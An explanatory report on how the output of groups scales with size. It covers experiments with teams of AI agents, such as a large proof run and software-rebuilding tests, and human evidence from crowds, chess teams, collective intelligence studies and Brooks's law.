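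Small differences in λ lead to enormous differences in the output of large groups. Naam notes that some models of AI speeding up its own development are optimistic about adding researchers. In one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Taken literally, a million copies would produce a thousand times as much as one copy at λ = 0.5, a million times as much at λ = 1 and about 190 million times as much on Chan's assumption. An exponent above 1 means that the productivity researchers gain from one another outweighs what they lose to duplicated work and delays. That can happen in a small team with complementary skills, but it is hard to believe of a million copies that know the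 same things.

No single λ is likely to hold from ten workers to a million in any case. A job with some serial steps has a fixed limit under Amdahl's law, whereas *n*<sup>λ</sup> keeps growing, so an exponent measured in a small team may flatter a large one. Measured values for AI teams and for human research also differ greatly from task to task. Before choosing a value, it is worth checking that the task is one that λ describes:

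| Kind of task | Formula | Result with 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Find one right answer that a reliable check can confirm | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> | Almost certain success if *p* = 1% on every problem |
| Choose between two answers by independent votes | Condorcet's theorem | Almost always right if *p* = 60%, almost always wrong if *p* = 40% |
| Average judgements that share errors | *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) | Worth 2 independent members if ρ = 0.5 |
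| Keep the best of many attempts | Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5264<sup>1/*n*</sup>) | 3.2 standard deviations above the average |
| Divide one job | *n*<sup>λ</sup> | The work of 32 if λ = 0.5, of 126 if λ = 0.7 |
| Combine parts that must all be right | *p*<sup>*n*</sup> | 37% success if *p* = 99.9% for each part |

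## What experiments with teams of AI agents have found

In a fixed time, ten agents can do ten times as much work as one, at about ten times the cost. If they get a better result, a single agent might have matched it by working ten times as long. To show that a team finds better answers, and not just the same answers sooner, an experiment must also give the single agent a comparable total budget. The most famous run of 2026 did not include this comparison.

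### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran the model.

The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that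 found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof that a computer could check.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written 41 tokens per second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. One copy writing 100 tokens per second would need 41 years to write that much. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*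 (2026).

Nobody knows whether the group had to be so large. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of this work, said on a podcast that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company had not tried because such runs are so expensive. He gave the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

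Brown's figure is a judgement, since he had no smaller run to compare, but some details of the run support it. About 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. But if a proof requires both a capable model and an enormous amount of work, dividing the credit between them by percentage means little. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that a single copy would have found the proof eventually. On that reading, the 10,000 agents produced the same answer sooner, though that could mean in four days instead of several years.

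The run also needed little human management. According to Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, OpenAI set the goals, changed direction once and passed ideas between groups, while the agents organized the work within each group themselves. Mollick, who teaches management, says he was wrong to expect that people would spend years learning how to organize groups of agents.

### Ten agents or a thousand?

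Anthropic compared groups of different sizes and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on tests of the model. According to Understanding AI, most of the gain from working in a group came from increasing the group from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents scored far higher than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Adding agents beyond about ten therefore mainly produced the same result sooner.

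A comparison of group sizes is hard to interpret if the model also changes. Suppose 50 agents finish a job in nine days, and 1,000 agents running a newer model later finish the same job in one day. The second group is 20 times as large and nine times as fast, so the parallelization exponent λ appears to be about 0.7. But if the newer model alone would have halved the time, the extra agents account for a factor of only 4.5, and λ falls to about 0.5. Separating the two effects would require running the same model at both group sizes.

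Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, kept the model the same. Their team at Microsoft Research had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. The programs included FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another. No agent was in charge. Each one read what the others were doing, claimed a piece of work, tested its result and merged it into the shared program. The score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes:

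| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling up to 128 agents added an average of 2.4 points, and each doubling after that added 1.4. Larger groups were also faster. 30% of the tests were passed within half an hour by 128 agents, within an hour by 32 agents, and within an hour and a half by 8 agents. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of roughly 0.4. This estimate is crude because the researchers checked only every half hour.

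With enough time, a single agent might also have reached the higher final scores. In six hours, 1,024 agents do as many hours of work as one agent does in 256 days, and nobody ran a single agent for that long. The experiment is better evidence that agents in very large groups can work together without obstructing each other. All the agents had identical instructions apart from an ID, yet in the group of 128 they began choosing reviewers with relevant experience, and in the group of 1,024 several specialized in merging other agents' work.

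### Teams against single agents with ample budgets

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that teams can do more than save time. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, released the paper on 17 September 2026. They tested small teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games in which the player has to work out the rules, controls and goal without instructions. The agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared a log of their findings. The researchers told them to start with different approaches and to adopt a teammate's only when it was clearly better.

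Teams of five agents solved 8.0% of the 25 games on average. The best of five agents working separately solved 2.2%, and matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. The team wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the 33 agents would have needed almost five times as many as the team.

In a game called LP85, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts (65%). Zero out of 64 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6% per agent. Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time, so luck does not explain the difference.

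Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had. On LP85, it never passed any level in more than 10% of its attempts. On another game, SB26, the team finished 15% of the time and the best of five separate agents about 8%, while the single agent with extra moves never finished. Extra moves alone were evidently no substitute for a team in these two games. When the researchers divided one agent's normal number of moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent because no member had enough moves to learn much.

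Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. A better model has therefore replaced the team at this task, as Brown's remark would suggest.

The agents benefited from one another's work in two engineering tasks. One task was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three covered an average of 94.5% of the area with pieces, while the best of 60 single agents covered 88.3%. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its program was too slow to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from a message about it and made it fast enough. The third added a bonus for touching the walls. Different members solved different stages of the problem, as Lorge and Solomon had suspected of human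 groups.

The other task was to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written a program of 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. The team was behind the separate agents for about the first hour, and needed about 20 hours to pass the human record.

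In all these tasks, agents could measure whether a change was an improvement. They could not do so reliably in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs. There, two cooperating agents did better than one but no better than two separate attempts. A team may abandon its best idea for a worse one if it cannot tell which is better.

Other comparisons at equal budgets are mixed:

- In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent tried to speed up software that runs language models on a Mac. When each had spent $200, the team had gained 5.6% and the single agent 4.7%, but the team had taken 8 hours and the single agent 20. By the 20-hour deadline, the team had spent $509 and gained 8.3%.
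- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that a single agent averaged 52.0 points on a machine-learning task after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours averaged 5.4 points more than one.
- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. The team had no significant advantage, even when the researchers allowed it two to three times as much computing.
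- A Stanford study, which The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes, found that a single agent generally does at least as well as a team with the same amount of computing, because information gets lost each time one agent hands work to another.

The first result comes from only one run of each kind, so the small difference at $200 may be due to chance. The second result probably differs from the third because the single agent had stopped improving. A team is most likely to produce a better answer when a single agent would otherwise spend its extra hours on small variations of an idea that no longer yields improvements.

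### Which tasks gain and which lose

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarizes a more systematic comparison that Google and its partners first released in December 2025. It covered 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. Teams did much better than single agents on tasks with parts that could be done in parallel, and worse on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

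*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems*, from the podcast My Weird Prompts, reports that a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on a test of financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. *Adaptive Agentic Scaling Framework (AASF)* reports that teams did 39% to 70% worse on tasks that require sequential reasoning, such as planning in the game Minecraft. Extra agents cannot shorten a chain of steps, and their messages use up part of the budget.

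*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, extended the comparison to 260 combinations, with the same instructions, tools and computing budgets for teams and single agents. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Adding agents was unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, the same figure as in the earlier version. A threshold of this kind correctly predicted whether a team would do better or worse than a single agent in 94% of further tests on two programming benchmarks.

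A threshold like this makes sense because a more capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays much the same. But the researchers call it a practical rule, not a universal principle. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so a single agent's performance is far from enough to predict how much a team will gain or lose.

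One later result points the other way. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams averaging between four and five workers did better than single agents at rebuilding programs, and gained most on the easier programs. The benchmark is hard enough that a single agent may still have plenty to improve even on these. When the lead agent had to wait for its workers to report, the team produced a better answer but took about 3.5 times as long as the single agent.

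Research questions are often easy to divide among agents. Claude Research, which has several copies of Claude search at once, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's own test, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). It also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so part of the improvement came from doing more work.

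### When larger groups do worse

Wang and colleagues compared running 100 agents for 12 hours separately, as ten teams of ten, and as one team of 100. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and a program scored every attempt, so picking the best was easy. The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and by an average of 27% across all 12. They also beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on each of the four tasks where the researchers tried it.

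The formula for the best of many attempts explains most of this. The best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 is about 1.5 above. Grouping the agents into tens therefore costs about one standard deviation, and pays if teamwork raises the average by more than that. On the machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The predicted best is

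52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7 for 100 separate agents

79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1 for ten teams of ten

The single team of 100 gets one attempt, so it has to rely on a higher average. But the average fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks, likely because agents copied each other. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but if all 100 agents do it, they end up exploring one solution.

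The evidence for the fall is weak because the researchers ran each large team only one to five times. The shared forum listed only new and unread posts for the largest teams, which may have contributed to the fall. Agensh kept improving up to 1,024 agents, probably because a large program has many separate parts to write, whereas the tasks here required one best solution.

Teams performed worse with a manager. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other, the team had to wait for the manager. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below an unmanaged team's average of 76.5.

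The Flag Game, a study by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard's Center for Brain Science, also suggests that a task can have too many agents. In its article on the study, Thomson Reuters suggests that a team's make-up may matter as well as its size.

The largest group, MoltBook, did worst. It is a social network for AI agents with over two million members. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions there to see whether the agents would solve them together. Over 98% of the posts got no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models behind many of the agents, answered 15.7% correctly on its own. Even on the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

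The researchers then tried easier tasks. They posted 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments, and 93 got no response. Agents made 12 attempts at the others, and 11 were right. In a game that required only posting the next number in a sequence, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and 6 of the 17 replies to the rest were correct.

These agents could combine information when they tried, but they rarely did. They had no common goal or reason to answer, and people on a social network might have ignored most of the posts too. The test is therefore strong evidence that large numbers of agents alone do not create collective intelligence, but only weak evidence about the limits of an organized group of the same size.

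### Training agents to cooperate

Many early experiments used agents trained to work alone. Brown says that reasoning models trained this way were distracted by messages from other agents and seemed to prefer working by themselves. In June 2025 he compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen, because they were individually capable but had no civilization.

Developers first dealt with this by specifying in the instructions how the agents should be organized. Anthropic gave the copies in Claude Research fixed roles, such as searching or checking citations, and specified how many copies to use. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that such arrangements would not last, because companies would train models by trial and error to divide up work and coordinate.

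With Kimi K2.5 in February 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained a coordinating agent to create other agents and give them work, while leaving those agents unchanged. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the group finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6 to 78.4.

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and rewards them for reaching goals together. Brown called this very difficult, and attributed the recent success mainly to models becoming more powerful and general. He did not say how much the new training adds, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model with and without it.

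Later groups of agents may therefore do more, and need less organization from people, than results from models that learned to work alone suggest. But better teamwork will not make 100 agents useful on a task that has work for only ten.

### Two estimates of the returns

Toby Ord estimates that λ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to what economists have found for human teams. At those values, 10,000 agents work 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run would take a single agent between one and six years. The pandoc runs, which used the same model, gave a rough value of 0.4, a little below his range.

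The estimate is for one model, and the economists' figures come from people. As Understanding AI notes, λ could rise as companies train agents to cooperate. It could also be higher in AI research, because Park and colleagues found teams most useful on long tasks with measurable progress, and AI research consists of such tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out more generally that technology can improve the ability to use many researchers at once, so any fixed λ is doubtful over a long period.

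Naam is more pessimistic. Looking mainly at experiments with up to about 100 agents, he concludes that adding agents makes a group much faster but does little to help it solve harder problems. He thinks these returns are logarithmic at best, meaning each tenfold increase in agents brings at most the same gain as the last. If they are exactly logarithmic, the gain from using a billion agents rather than one is only 4.5 times the gain from using 100. If λ were 0.5, a billion agents would produce over 3,000 times as much as 100.

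This matters to the argument that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. If each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last, the research needed grows exponentially, while each doubling of the number of agents adds only a constant amount of research. Naam infers that more copies of today's models could not keep this self-improvement going without the kind of breakthroughs he doubts they would make.

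He also cites OpenAI's figures for its own staff. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. This is not a measurement of λ, because the number of experiments also depends on the available chips and does not reflect whether experiments were better chosen.

Most of Naam's evidence consists of test scores, which are a poor measure of how much a group produces. Scores have a maximum, so gains must eventually level off. How scores rise with group size also depends on how the agents are organized. Wang and colleagues found that separate agents had almost stopped improving by 100 agents, while teams of ten were still gaining. Naam acknowledges that there is little data on large groups and that the returns may change.

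Naam and Ord are partly estimating different things. λ describes how much sooner a group finishes a given job, while Naam's curves describe how much further it gets on a hard one. The pandoc runs show both effects. Using 16 times as many agents reached 30% about three times as fast, but an eightfold increase, from 128 to 1,024 agents, added only four points to the final score. Ord's range can reasonably be used to forecast when a job will be finished, but a forecast that copies will solve problems beyond any single one of them needs evidence more like the LP85 result, and there is not much of that yet.

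Even the gain in speed may be modest in AI research, because experiments take time to run and have to share a limited supply of chips. Brown does not expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times faster soon, though he did not rule out a threefold speedup.

### What testing one agent leaves unmeasured

Developers commonly test a model by running one agent on each task, perhaps several times, and averaging the scores. One task in Wang and colleagues' experiments was to write out the proof of a theorem by Lennart Carleson in a form that a computer can check. All the agents used the same model, and a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8.

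The average of single runs doesn't show the best result that many attempts can achieve, or what agents can build from one another's partial results. The second is harder to correct for, because no calculation from the single scores would have predicted the 54.8. What agents can build together depends on whether they write messages that others can use, and whether they recognize a better idea when they read one.

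Tests of dangerous abilities have the same gap. On a task that required attacking a web browser, a single agent averaged 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 16, and a team of ten averaged 5.40. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what teams can do. Testers also have to consider how much an attacker could spend. On the Carleson task, eight teams of the much smaller Qwen model scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for five agents of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price.

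A group can also score lower than a single agent. On MoltBook, two million agents together answered far fewer questions than one of the models behind them did alone. The Opus 5.5 system card comes closer to what forecasters need, because it shows how the scores of groups of several sizes change over a period of hours. Forecasters can use such a chart to see whether small groups eventually catch up with large ones, and how long that takes.

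## What crowds, teams and firms show about human groups

Most experiments with teams of AI agents have lasted hours or days, whereas psychologists have been comparing groups of people with individuals for over a century, and firms stay in business for decades. Whether a group outperforms an individual depends heavily on which individual it is compared with. A group can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best member would alone. A collective superintelligence would have to outperform its best member by a wide margin.

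### Guessing the weight of an ox

In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and published the results as *Vox Populi* (1907). *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct some small errors. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, and the 787 legible guesses had a median of 1,208 pounds and a mean of 1,197.

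Half the entrants guessed between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so a typical guess was wrong by about 37 pounds. The median and the mean were both much closer, but neither beat the best entrant, who also guessed 1,197. Another 40 entrants did at least as well as the median. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* repeats the common but mistaken claim that the median was better than every individual guess.

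But nobody could have identified the winner beforehand, and the winner may just have been lucky. The mean was a much safer choice than the guess of any entrant picked in advance. The crowd was also less ordinary than the story suggests. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that most people who entered such contests were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living.

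A group's average beats its average member partly as a matter of arithmetic. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. Their average guess of 95 has a squared error of 25, which is the 250 minus the variance of their guesses, 225. This relation always holds, and a variance cannot be negative, so the average guess is never worse than the members are on average, measured by squared error. It can still be worse than the best member's guess. If the second person had guessed 98, the average would have been 89, which is off by 11 rather than 2.

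### Seeing other people's guesses

Galton's entrants filled in their cards separately. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's guesses. They asked 144 students, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy, so they had no reason to agree just to fit in.

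Seeing others' guesses made the students' own guesses much more similar, but it did not significantly reduce the error of their combined estimate. The students nevertheless became more confident, and an outsider who saw them agree might also have trusted them more.

By the formula above, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' own errors must also fall. This helps to explain why Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their students answered 16 questions, discussed each one for 90 seconds in an online chat of eight to ten people, and then answered again. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question. But this test measured individual answers, which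 discussion can bring closer to the group's collective estimate without making that estimate more accurate.

A few enormous guesses can make a simple average far too high. On the question about Swiss murders, the students' first guesses averaged 838, but the true number was 198. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that discussion was more likely to improve a group's average when the first guesses included a few very large ones, because discussion reduced the influence of those guesses. When the guesses were spread more evenly, giving everyone an equal say worked better.

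Louis Rosenberg, who heads the company Unanimous AI, wants to extend discussion to much larger groups. He calls his goal "collective superintelligence", but he means networks of people, with AI to help them talk. His software divides a crowd into small chat rooms and puts an AI agent in each, which repeats that room's main arguments in a neighbouring room. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, had 241 people in 47 rooms spend four minutes estimating the number of gumballs in a photographed jar. They chose from ten possible answers, and the software calculated an estimate from the support for each. These were the errors:

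| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Conversation among 241 people | 12% |
| Average of 241 separate answers | 25% |
| GPT-4, working from the same photograph | 42% |
| Average individual | 55% |

The conversation did better than the average member and the simple average of the crowd. It probably did not beat the best member, since some of the 241 people likely chose the closest of the ten answers. The trial involved only one jar, and all three researchers work for the company. Earlier trials of the chat system measured participation instead of accuracy. In one, groups of 48 people wrote 51% more than groups in an ordinary chat room. None of the groups in these trials came close to collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

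### Kasparov against the World

Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against "the World" pitted a crowd against the best individual player. It lasted from 21 June to 22 October. The World played the move with the most votes (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999), and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, but voters could choose others.

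The World team chose its moves by vote, but a much smaller group did most of the analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, while 10 to 20 regular analysts worked on an online bulletin board. One coach, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from strong players elsewhere. She published them as a tree of possible moves and replies, so that others did not waste time on lines that had already failed. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended, according to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*.

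After 50 moves the World still had good chances of a draw. On move 51 a weaker move narrowly beat the one Krush and most of the analysts wanted, and some people claimed to have voted for it many times. Microsoft said this was impossible, but a member of the team then cast 5% of the votes on a later move by himself. Later analysis suggests the World could have drawn until its mistake on move 54. On move 58 an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the World chose a move that lost quickly. Kasparov won four moves later.

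The World played far better than its average voter. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Nielsen argues that the World also played better than any of its members could have alone, which is harder to establish. A chess player who commented on his essay rated Krush 300 to 400 points below Kasparov, and Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who sent her ideas, about 150 points below Kasparov. By the Elo formula, Krush could expect to score 0.09 to 0.15 points per game against Kasparov, and Khalifman 0.30. A long, even game that ended in defeat would therefore be surprising for Krush alone, but much less so for Khalifman.

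The slow pace also helped the World. With a day for each move, weaker players could consult books and try out variations on a board. Both sides also used chess programs. Kasparov, however, could read much of the World's discussion. In an earlier game against another champion, Anatoly Karpov, the World had no coordinator like Krush and did much worse. This suggests her work mattered more than the number of voters, though two games against different opponents are not a controlled comparison.

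Later crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 more than 143,000 people with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). On move five, 35% of them voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it came within 700 votes of being played. By then any phone could run a program stronger than Carlsen, so a few voters who consulted one could have made a big difference.

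### Teams and their best members

Small teams that meet in person outperform their best members more often. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported on 222 teams of students who had worked together throughout a course. The students took tests alone and then retook them as a team, and 97% of the teams scored higher than their best member.

The psychologists Scott Tindale and James Larson replied that such a team need not discover anything new. Suppose one member knows 80 of 100 answers, and another knows only 70, but these include ten that the first does not. If they can tell who is right, they will score 90 together, using only answers that one of them already knew. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the members knowing different things.

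Groups can also reason better than their members. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code in which letters stood for digits, and asked them to solve it by proposing equations and seeing the results. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, and the puzzle had a solution that members could check.

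### The collective intelligence factor

Some people do well on nearly every kind of mental test, and psychologists summarize this tendency with a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28.

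The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain a set of correlations. The first factor accounted for 43% of the differences in the groups' scores and the next for only 18%, much as in intelligence tests for individuals. They called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer. The average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, and that of its most intelligent member at 0.13. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five, gave similar results.

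Three characteristics went with a high *c* when the researchers combined the studies:

- Members were good at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes (a correlation of 0.26).
- Members took more equal turns in conversation. The correlation between *c* and inequality in speaking turns was −0.41.
- The group included a larger proportion of women (0.23), mainly because women did better on the test with the photographs.

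None of these is a strong effect, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The study also compares groups with each other, so a group with a high *c* can still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), by Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson, argued that there was not yet enough statistical evidence for a general factor. Among other concerns, it argued that such a factor can appear if a few groups make little effort on every task, and that the factor explains little of the performance on some tasks. The figures from the first study support the second point. The factor accounts for 74% of the variation in group reasoning puzzles, but only about 14% in brainstorming and 18% in moral reasoning. Woolley, Kim and Malone defended the factor in their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

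Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta questioned whether *c* is separate from the members' own intelligence. They ran three studies with 312 people in all, and *Smart groups of smart people* (2016) concluded that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. The original study's 40 groups were too few to rule out a substantial link, since the observed correlation of 0.19 between *c* and average intelligence is compatible with a true value as high as 0.47. But the combined studies, with 192 groups, found a correlation of only 0.15, so sample size alone does not explain the disagreement.

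*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people, and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This is the largest body of evidence for *c*, but Woolley and Thomas Malone, two of the original researchers, co-wrote the paper. *g versus c*, a separate review of 19 samples, found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

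In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the data from the 22 studies and found that three related factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, described the data well. Some groups seem to do better than others across a range of tasks, and cooperation contributes to this. There is much weaker support for the claim that their members' intelligence hardly matters, since even Riedl and colleagues rank individual skill second.

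### Does diversity beat ability?

If teams gain from having members who know different things, a varied team might do better than a team of the best individuals. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that this can happen. In their model, each solver starts from a possible solution and improves it until they get stuck, and then the next solver takes over. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

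- No solver ever makes a solution worse, but none can always reach the best solution alone.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.

In a very large pool of randomly drawn solvers, where several can be of the same type, a large enough group picked at random will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best performers. The best performers will all be of the same type, so they will get stuck in the same places.

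For example, suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can improve solutions 1 and 2 to solution 3, but cannot improve solution 3. Bob can improve solution 1 to solution 2 and solution 3 to solution 4, but cannot improve solution 2. Ann is the better solver, because she reaches an average of 3.25 points over all four starting points and Bob reaches 3. But two solvers like Ann still get stuck at 3 unless they start at 4, while Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

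The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. The group of "best" solvers is one solver repeated, and the theorem assumes that this solver sometimes gets stuck. The random group does well because it is large enough to include every type, and the theorem assumes that some type can always make progress. Thompson also found an error in the original statement, which an additional assumption repairs. In her view, the theorem is mathematically trivial and has no bearing on real teams.

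Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that a varied team of people will beat a team of experts. Hong and Page also ran simulations, in which a group of ten randomly chosen solvers scored about 94.5 out of 100 and a group of the ten best scored about 92.6. But they assigned the values of the solutions at random, so being good at one problem was little help with the next. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues showed in 2019 that groups of the best solvers can outperform random groups when similar solutions have similar values, as they often do in practice. The theorem does identify a weakness of teams whose members all think alike, but how much this harms their performance depends on the problem.

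### Adding people to a project

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which became known as Brooks's law. People who already know the project have to spend time training the new ones. Someone also has to divide the work again, and a larger team has more people to keep informed.

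Brooks gives the example of three people who have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only a quarter of it, so nine person-months remain. Without help, they will need another three months and finish a month late. If two people join and one of the original three spends a month training them, the other two original members do two person-months of work in that time, which leaves seven for a team of five. The team finishes after another 1.4 months, so the newcomers save a little over two weeks.

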